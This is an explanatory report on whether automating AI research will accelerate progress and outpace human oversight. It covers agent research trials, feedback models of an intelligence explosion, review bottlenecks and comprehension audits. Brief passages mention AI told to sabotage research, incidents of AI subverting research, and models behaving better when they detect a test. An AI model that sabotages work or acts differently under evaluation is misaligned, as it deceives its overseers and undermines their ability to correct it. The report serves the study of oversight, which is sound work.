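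Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions instead of a score to improve. The questions came from the researchers behind two unpublished papers. Each went to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The same researchers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their papers received 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

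The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the weak results as evidence that the ideas were wrong, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

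Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsh. Other tests had similar results, though. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop but rated their novelty low. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a model faster, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

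### How both sets of results can be true

The results differ partly because the tests used different models. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, so it wasn't clearly better than the experts there either. Neither Epoch AI nor Kirgis and colleagues tested the newer Opus 5.5.

The tasks also differ in how much help the agents get from a score. In TasteVal, a fast and reliable score follows each experiment, so a model can see whether a change helped before trying another. Kirgis's agents had no comparable feedback to show them that they were on the wrong track. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of their problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted this harder version, but the drop is what we would expect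 if models depend heavily on a clean score.

TasteVal also required little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, and about 92% of the experts' solutions only followed or combined existing methods. So these problems rewarded tuning and combining known techniques, and Opus 5.5 did that better than the experts.

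Epoch AI compared models with a human success that was good enough to publish. Most human researchers would probably also fail if asked to invent something equally good with 3,000 hours of chip time. To know how far the models are behind people, we would need to give a group of researchers the same task.

In all three studies, AI systems showed a weakness in interpreting results. The best human experts in TasteVal measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just chance variation. This does limited harm when a separate test, hidden from the model, determines the final score. In open-ended research, it can leave a supervisor with a well-written report of a result that isn't real.

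### The speed-up so far

In August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the work that month. Benzinga reports that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products and internal systems.

These statements are consistent. If the 26% is a share of the time people would have needed, and Claude did this part instantly, then by Amdahl's law research would be about 1.35 times as fast if nothing else sped up. To double its pace, the company would also have to cut the time for everything else by about a third. This calculation does not cover whether gains of this size would lead to further gains.

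### What companies publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that cover both how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee it. They recommend using the metrics together because each has serious weaknesses. Benchmarks, for example, become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a standard coding test, and that score is effectively the maximum according to Import AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

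| Metric | What is public |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on tests of research skills | Companies commonly publish results |
| 2. Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | Some studies, including outside work such as TasteVal |
| 3. Whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Related experiments, which may not resemble companies' real systems |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Several companies publish results with new models |
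| 5. Fall in the computing needed for a given performance | Outside researchers can estimate it |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Anthropic and OpenAI publish some |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI says that people still make them |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | OpenAI covers this |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | No section in OpenAI's November report |
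| 10. Incidents of AI subverting research | OpenAI has disclosed individual incidents |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outsiders can estimate the number |
| 12. How companies divide their computing between activities | OpenAI has published part of this |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | OpenAI compares agent use with labour costs |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | No section in OpenAI's November report |

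Companies now publish considerably more about their use of AI in development than they did when Chan and colleagues wrote. Anthropic (2025) had already surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of AI. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) has sections on code, experiments, researchers' time, their views on AI, and the cost of agents relative to labour. Nearly all of this concerns how much AI does and how much work gets done.

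Much less is public about whether people catch the mistakes. Of the 14 metrics, only the ninth tracks the oversight gap directly. A company would label each piece of AI-generated work with the amount of checking it received, and later count the defects. If it found 5 faulty changes among 500 that had been carefully reviewed and 40 among another 500 that nobody had reviewed, it would know roughly how much careful review reduced defects and how many were getting through without review. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take companies more effort than any other oversight metric they recommend, because it requires a system for tagging the work and regular analysis afterwards.

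## Whether automated research makes progress speed itself up

The third claim in the chain is that automating research keeps progress accelerating, even if nobody adds researchers or computing power, because better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI.

### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good made this argument in talks in 1962 and 1963, and then in print in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

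Good added that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage usually omit this condition, though flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* gives it in full. The condition is strange because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they could rely on its advice only if they already had good reason to think it docile. It also applies only to the benefits, since in Good's argument the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile.

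Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose each machine takes a year to design its successor, and the successive improvements are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else slows the cycle of improvement.

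### The feedback model

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduced the question to r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Quality here mostly means efficiency, so software that is twice as good gets the same results from half the computing.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more work than the last, because total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) every time. The time needed therefore changes by

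next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.89 times as long, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long, and progress slows. The differences look small, but they compound. This is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

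| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point. An r above 1 means that progress would accelerate for a while, but it doesn't determine how far progress would go. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore adds three quantities to the model: how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, how far software is from its limits, and how much researchers lose by working in parallel. If the AI researchers often duplicate one another's work, acceleration is gentler but still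 requires an r above 1.

Other assumptions in the simple model matter more. It assumes that people do none of the research, that the AI researchers have all the chips they need for their experiments, and that a value of r estimated from the past work of human researchers also applies to AI.

Finally, the model treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is just as doubtful that enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher would match a brilliant one.

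### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Taking logarithms converts these multiples into growth rates of about 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of about 1.07.

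Other estimates use different fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied both language models and computer vision. Tadepalli compares them:

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none given | 1–4 |
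| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The value of r can also change with the definition of research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips used for experiments and assume that total effort tripled each year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency figure by that growth in effort lowers r from 1.07 to about 0.84, which changes the result from a slight acceleration to a slowdown.

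Better data on efficiency would help most. Published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of about ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model. AI companies could measure the rate on their own systems, and Cunningham and colleagues put it near the top of the list of figures they ask companies to publish.

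### Work that AI can't yet do

By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of the research, AI can make the whole at most ten times as fast. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of what remains. Tadepalli therefore gives two conditions for an explosion. Efficiency has to improve fast enough, which is what r measures, and the share of work that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. Neither is enough alone. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

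Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. The calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long the task takes a person. Given the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each time the length of task that models can complete doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that people still had to do. Three doublings would leave people with about 6% of the work they had at the start.

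On this measure, the human share is shrinking 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency seems the more likely obstacle, since it was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations.

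I would trust the 3.45 less than the r of 1.07.

METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, but research often doesn't. Choosing a research question may take a person an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of coding. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, managed the engineering but misread their weak results.

### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing that experiments need. Researchers can often test an idea only by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, a thousand times as many AI researchers may help it choose better experiments, but they won't let it run more than ten.

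Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour replaces computing easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop progress from accelerating. In the other version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading models, labour hardly replaces computing at all, and progress can't take off without more chips. They had limited data on computing and wages, and suggest randomised experiments to settle the question.

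One reply is that efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. This works if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but they may not be. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found that pre-training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some improvements apparently help only in big training runs, so AI researchers might find a better algorithm and then have to wait for the chips to use it.

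Another reply is that the stock of chips isn't fixed. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. That loop could add to an acceleration, but its speed is limited by how long it takes to build factories and power stations and to get planning permission. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

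### Diminishing returns

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data. The estimates of r account for this, but only at the rate ideas became harder to find in the past. Returns could fall faster once software nears its limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that use.

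AI may also improve some parts of a system much more than others. Suppose training has two steps that each cost $50, and AI cuts the cost of one to $5. The total falls from $100 to $55, so the same budget buys about 1.8 times as much training. Even if that step became free, the budget would buy only twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the step AI has improved less makes up most of the cost.

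So far there is little sign of a general limit on efficiency gains. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency. However, people made most of those gains, with more staff and chips every year.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI can improve quickly in the laboratory and still change the world slowly, because organisations have to change how they work to use a new technology. That took decades with electricity, and organisations have good reasons to be careful where mistakes are dangerous.

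The argument that adoption will be slow applies better to hospitals and banks than to AI companies. Toner and colleagues note that AI researchers know their own models' strengths and weaknesses, and develop them partly for use in their own work. Slow adoption elsewhere might reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but it would do little to stop a company from automating its own research.

Automated research could make AI research advance faster than everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work.

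### How strong the loop is now

The model with r describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that researchers must become about 15% more productive with each extra point on the index for progress to accelerate without outside help.

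They then compare this threshold with actual productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' productivity over the same 16 points.

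Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be a little over 4%. But these are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

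### What experts expect

Toner and colleagues describe a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is. They often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

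Toner and colleagues describe four of these pictures. In an "explosion", AI makes research 20% more productive at first, then ten times as productive, then a hundred times, and overcomes each obstacle it meets. In a "fizzle", AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the extra research yields too little to keep the gains growing. An explosion corresponds to an r above 1, and a fizzle to an r below 1. In the "Amdahl's law" picture, AI never learns to do certain tasks, and those tasks limit how fast research can go. In the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Tadepalli's model can't represent this last picture, because its list of research tasks never grows.

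More data may not settle the disagreement, because both sides can explain the same evidence until an obstacle either stops progress or is overcome. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, some people saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected rapid improvement once those were fixed. Similarly, rapid automation of coding could be the start of an explosion, or it could mean that AI is getting through the easy tasks and will soon reach the hard ones.

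GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) is more confident. Its authors include Chan, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and produce years of progress in months or less, with little or no human oversight of the research.

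The evidence supports "could", but not much more. Tadepalli, who also works at GovAI, published a central estimate only just above the threshold a month later, and Cunningham and colleagues put the current feedback loop below it. Millions of AI researchers would also have to share the chips available for experiments.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet 16 expressed scepticism at some point about whether the improvements would compound. At least 11 must have done both. Of the 21 who clearly addressed whether current trends would continue until AI could match human AI researchers, 12 expected that they would. The sceptics often thought that AI would first need a breakthrough in something like memory,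 creativity or research taste.

People at AI companies took the idea that automated research could make progress speed itself up more seriously than academics did. The interviewees suggested that believers choose to work at these companies, that staff see progress at first hand, and that companies have reasons to exaggerate. All three explanations could be true, and 25 interviews can't show how much each contributes.

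### Why a modest speed-up could strain supervision

Supervisors can fall behind even if progress never speeds itself up, because some of their work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every six months, and outside evaluators need four months to test each one. They have two months to act on their findings before the next model arrives. If research becomes 1.5 times as fast, the next model arrives just as they finish testing. If it becomes twice as fast, the developer replaces each model a month before its test results are ready.

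An r below 1 would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose software has been doubling in efficiency every six months, and AI then takes over the research and makes it three times as fast. With an r of 0.8, progress would start slowing down immediately. But the first six doublings would still take only about 19 months, instead of 36 at the old pace, so supervisors would have about half the time to deal with the same changes.

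Safety research might speed up too, but probably by less. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that AI can more easily automate work with a clear score. Developers can score a model's coding far more easily than its honesty, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern, though they also note that AI could help build defences and oversight tools. If capabilities research became three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, safety researchers would complete a third less work than before for each new generation of models.

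Institutions have even less room to speed up. In 17 of the 25 interviews, Field found concern about "adaptation lag", a widening gap between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions can understand and respond to it. A narrow acceleration would make the gap harder to notice, because the biggest changes would happen inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders might see few effects until the resulting systems were already in use. But if those systems needed new data and practical trials before they could do much elsewhere, governments would have some time to respond.

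## How speed and volume overwhelm human review

Supervisors can fall behind when a machine acts before they can react or produces more than they can check. If faster AI development makes either problem worse, the need for oversight may grow faster than the oversight people provide, which is the fourth claim in the chain. Norbert Wiener described the problem of machines acting too fast for people to react in 1960.

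### Why an off switch is not enough

Wiener argued that human action works by feedback, in which people act, see what happens and correct themselves. To stop a machine in time, they need both a way to stop it and information that something is going wrong. He compared a lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles may work perfectly, but the patients can't stand up because they get no information about their muscles' position. If a machine handles its data faster than its owners can follow, they may have a working off switch but not know they need to use it until it is too late.

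One of his examples was a car that runs into a wall before the driver can react. Another was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This could happen even if the factory were slow, because the owner finds out so late.

A rough formula covers both cases:

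harm = harm per unit of time × (time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene)

If an AI agent works ten times as fast and people take as long as before to stop it, the same mistake does ten times as much damage, even though the agent is no more likely to make it. Speed and delay multiply in the same way when a driver at 100 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to react and travels about 42 metres before braking, or when a factory makes 10,000 unwanted bottles a day for 180 days and ends up with 1.8 million.

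The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, which it often doesn't. An agent that deletes a database does all the damage at once, while a flawed dataset may do none until a company trains a model on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a company may never detect flaws that reach a trained model, and that fixing them is expensive because the model has to be retrained. In that respect, AI research is more like the bottle factory than the car.

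### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms faced the problem of delay before AI companies did. In the summer of 2012, a technician at the American trading firm Knight Capital copied new software to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. When the market opened on August 1, an obsolete function on the eighth server started sending orders and didn't stop once they were filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million unintended trades, which cost it over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

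In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported delays at every step. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once staff knew something was wrong, they had trouble finding the cause. They first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the obsolete function too.

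The engineering response to this kind of failure is an automatic halt. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, American exchanges began pausing trading in individual stocks when their prices swung suddenly, and in 2013 they began replacing those pauses with price limits. People still decide when trading should stop, but they set the conditions in advance, so a halt no longer depends on how quickly someone notices and reacts.

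An automatic halt works only if the right measure triggers it. A pause triggered by price changes won't stop a firm from losing money on stocks whose prices hardly move. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate those positions grew, it would have reached the limit in less than a second.

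AI developers can similarly cap what an agent spends or how many files it may delete, and they can make mistakes easier to undo. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team behind Anthropic's coding tool tries new features on Anthropic's own staff first and puts them behind switches so that engineers can turn them off quickly. Engineers can then intervene sooner, but somebody or something still has to notice the fault. A misleading experimental result, unlike a bad trade, has no price that a computer can check immediately.

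### The arithmetic of review

Even if nothing is urgent, people may have too much to read. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace with coding because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents now write code faster than anyone can read it.

Suppose agents make 400 changes a day to a company's code, and 2% of them, or 8, are faulty. People review 100 changes chosen at random, which include 2 faulty ones on average. They catch 70% of those, or 1.4, so 6.6 faulty changes a day go undetected. If the agents' output doubles but people still review only 100 changes, 14.6 go undetected. The table shows what happens if the company then improves one part of the process.

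| Situation | Faults made per day | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 changes | 8 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 800 changes, same review | 16 | 1.4 | 14.6 |
| 800 changes, people catch 90% of faults in what they read | 16 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| 800 changes, people read 200 | 16 | 2.8 | 13.2 |
| 800 changes, people read the riskiest 100, which are four times as likely to be faulty | 16 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| 800 changes, fault rate falls to 1% | 8 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
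| 800 changes, both better targeting and the lower fault rate | 8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

More careful reading hardly helps, because most of the faults are in changes that nobody reads. Doubling the number of changes reviewed doesn't help much either. To get back to 6.6 missed faults a day by reading more, people would have to review about 671 changes a day, nearly seven times as many as before. This is because the extra 400 changes add 8 faults, and at this fault rate people have to read about 71 changes to catch one.

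Better targeting and a lower fault rate each help more. But halving the fault rate doesn't quite make up for doubling the output, because reviewers then find fewer faults in the same number of changes. Only combining the two leaves the company better off than it was at the start.

The calculation counts every fault equally, which a real company wouldn't do. Six misaligned buttons matter less than one bug in the code that grades a model's safety tests. A company that sends its most dangerous changes to human reviewers could therefore reduce harm even while more faults get past review.

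### What happens to review when companies adopt agents

The largest study of this problem suggests that ordinary companies are coping. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied 655 firms with about 720,000 engineers before and after the firms adopted AI coding agents. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the number of proposed changes rose by 35.7%, and the time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. The firms shifted labour from coding to review, with coding labour falling by an estimated 22.7% and review labour rising by 43.4%.

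Reviewers also wrote more comments per change, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software developer, had written that most teams respond to the flood of code by approving it without proper checks, but he retracted the claim two days later, after reading the study. He still cautions that firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering, as all of these did, may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages, which are not the same as bug reports.

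A queue for review can mean that people are still reading everything and refusing to be hurried, so it isn't necessarily a failure of oversight. But it gives managers a strong reason to weaken review. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. A company could speed up review with better tools or by approving more changes unread, and at first its approval times would look the same either way.

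Companies can't easily clear the review queue by hiring more people either. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that much of the gain from AI disappears between writing software and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple model with that elasticity, where the two start out equally important, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26% if human effort stayed fixed.

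The evidence from open-source AI projects is less encouraging. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations and counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output grew to about 2.8 times its earlier level. These figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

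The decline in human comments per line of code doesn't prove that people paid less attention, because the code may be better or an AI reviewer may have already pointed out the problems. The share of changes that received any human review also stayed fairly steady. It remained near 80% for changes without detectable AI use, and the apparent gap between these and AI-assisted changes vanished when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026.

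### Anthropic's moving bottleneck

The firms Chen and Stratton studied had to absorb about a third more changes, and Anthropic has had to absorb a far larger increase. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, Anthropic would have needed about 52 people reviewing for eight hours a day in May and more than 625 in September.

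In June, Anthropic wrote that human code review had become "a new bottleneck" in its work. In October, it said the bottleneck was now the infrastructure for storing, building and testing code. Review can stop being a bottleneck either because people have become better at checking code or because they have stopped checking most of it, so the change is not necessarily good news for oversight.

In an example of the better targeting in the table, the Claude Code team has chosen to have people read less. Automated tests and several AI reviewers check each change, and then a classifier determines whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Wang says the goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without increasing failures.

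Between June and September, the number of changes merged more than doubled, while the share that engineers later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. These results look good so far, but the team could still have slightly more failures to deal with, even though each change is more reliable. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 changes and reversed 50 of them, then with twice as many changes and a share 40% lower, it would reverse 60 out of 2,000.

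A count of reversals also includes only the faults that someone noticed and chose to fix by reversing the change, and the team sometimes fixes a fault with a further change instead. Faults in a coding tool are relatively easy to notice, because users complain when it breaks. A subtle error in an experiment may produce no complaints, so these results are weaker evidence about whether the same approach would be safe for research.

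In June, Anthropic also reported that an automated review of every change would have caught, before release, roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Some very good engineers had missed these bugs. If such a reviewer also caught a third of the faults that escaped in the example, their number would fall from 14.6 to 9.7, a big improvement but still more than the 6.6 before output doubled. Anthropic's figure doesn't include false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time. Whether AI reviewers can be trusted to do more of this work is a separate problem.

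Code review helps engineers find faults and learn how the rest of the system works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. That was probably true of most large programs before AI. It would be more worrying if there were important parts that nobody understood.

### Comprehension audits

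Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI's output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for people to understand, a problem researchers have long worried about. An expert might be able to understand any one of a thousand experiments but have time for only twenty. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

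In 2024, a group of AI scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues reply that approval means nothing if the people who give it don't understand what they're approving. Their comprehension audits therefore test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, much as an oral exam tests a doctoral student.

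Independent expert auditors pick a completed piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain what happens inside a neural network, since no one in the industry can do that well.

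At least one person has to be able to answer on each important point. If nobody can, the team fails, and the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the team would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected systems. Individuals wouldn't be punished, because that might lead them to hide what they don't know.

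The main attraction of audits is that their number doesn't have to grow with output. If a share p of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the company has a hundred projects or ten thousand. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to find one dangerous project among thousands unless auditors know where to look.

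Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The lead explains the design well and says that the system excludes any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where this happens, and they discover that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore beat one that finished. The team had reviewed every change and passed every test, but it fails the audit because nobody knew the system did this.

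In another invented case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run, without a good justification. The team passes the audit because the engineer can explain what happened and recognises the weakness when questioned. Audits can show that people understand their work, but they don't guarantee that it is right. They also take place after the team has finished the work, so they do little about Wiener's problem of delay.

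No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is very little for a large AI company. They admit that a pilot with no failures would be hard to interpret, since either the staff could understand their work or the auditors could have asked the wrong questions. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might also hesitate to fail anyone.

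### Whether automation gives people more time to check

The opposing argument is that automation will narrow the oversight gap by freeing people's time and leaving better records. Chan and colleagues compare this to the move from assembly language, in which programmers spell out each processor operation, to modern programming languages. Programmers gave up direct control of the details, but they can now write much more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

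Chen and Stratton's results support part of this case, because firms did move labour from coding to review. But people can free up that time only once. Suppose an engineer spends 24 hours a week writing code and 6 reviewing it. If agents do all the writing and the engineer spends the freed hours on review, review time grows fivefold. By comparison, the number of changes at Anthropic grew twelvefold in four months. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers might instead spend the freed time making AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

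The comparison with programming languages has a weakness too. A compiler, the program that translates code for the processor, applies the same rules every time and rarely has bugs, whereas an agent may misunderstand an instruction or follow its wording in a way nobody wanted. Better records would help people find out what went wrong more quickly once they suspect a problem, but only if someone reads them. Heavy reliance on agents could also leave reviewers less able to recognise faults.

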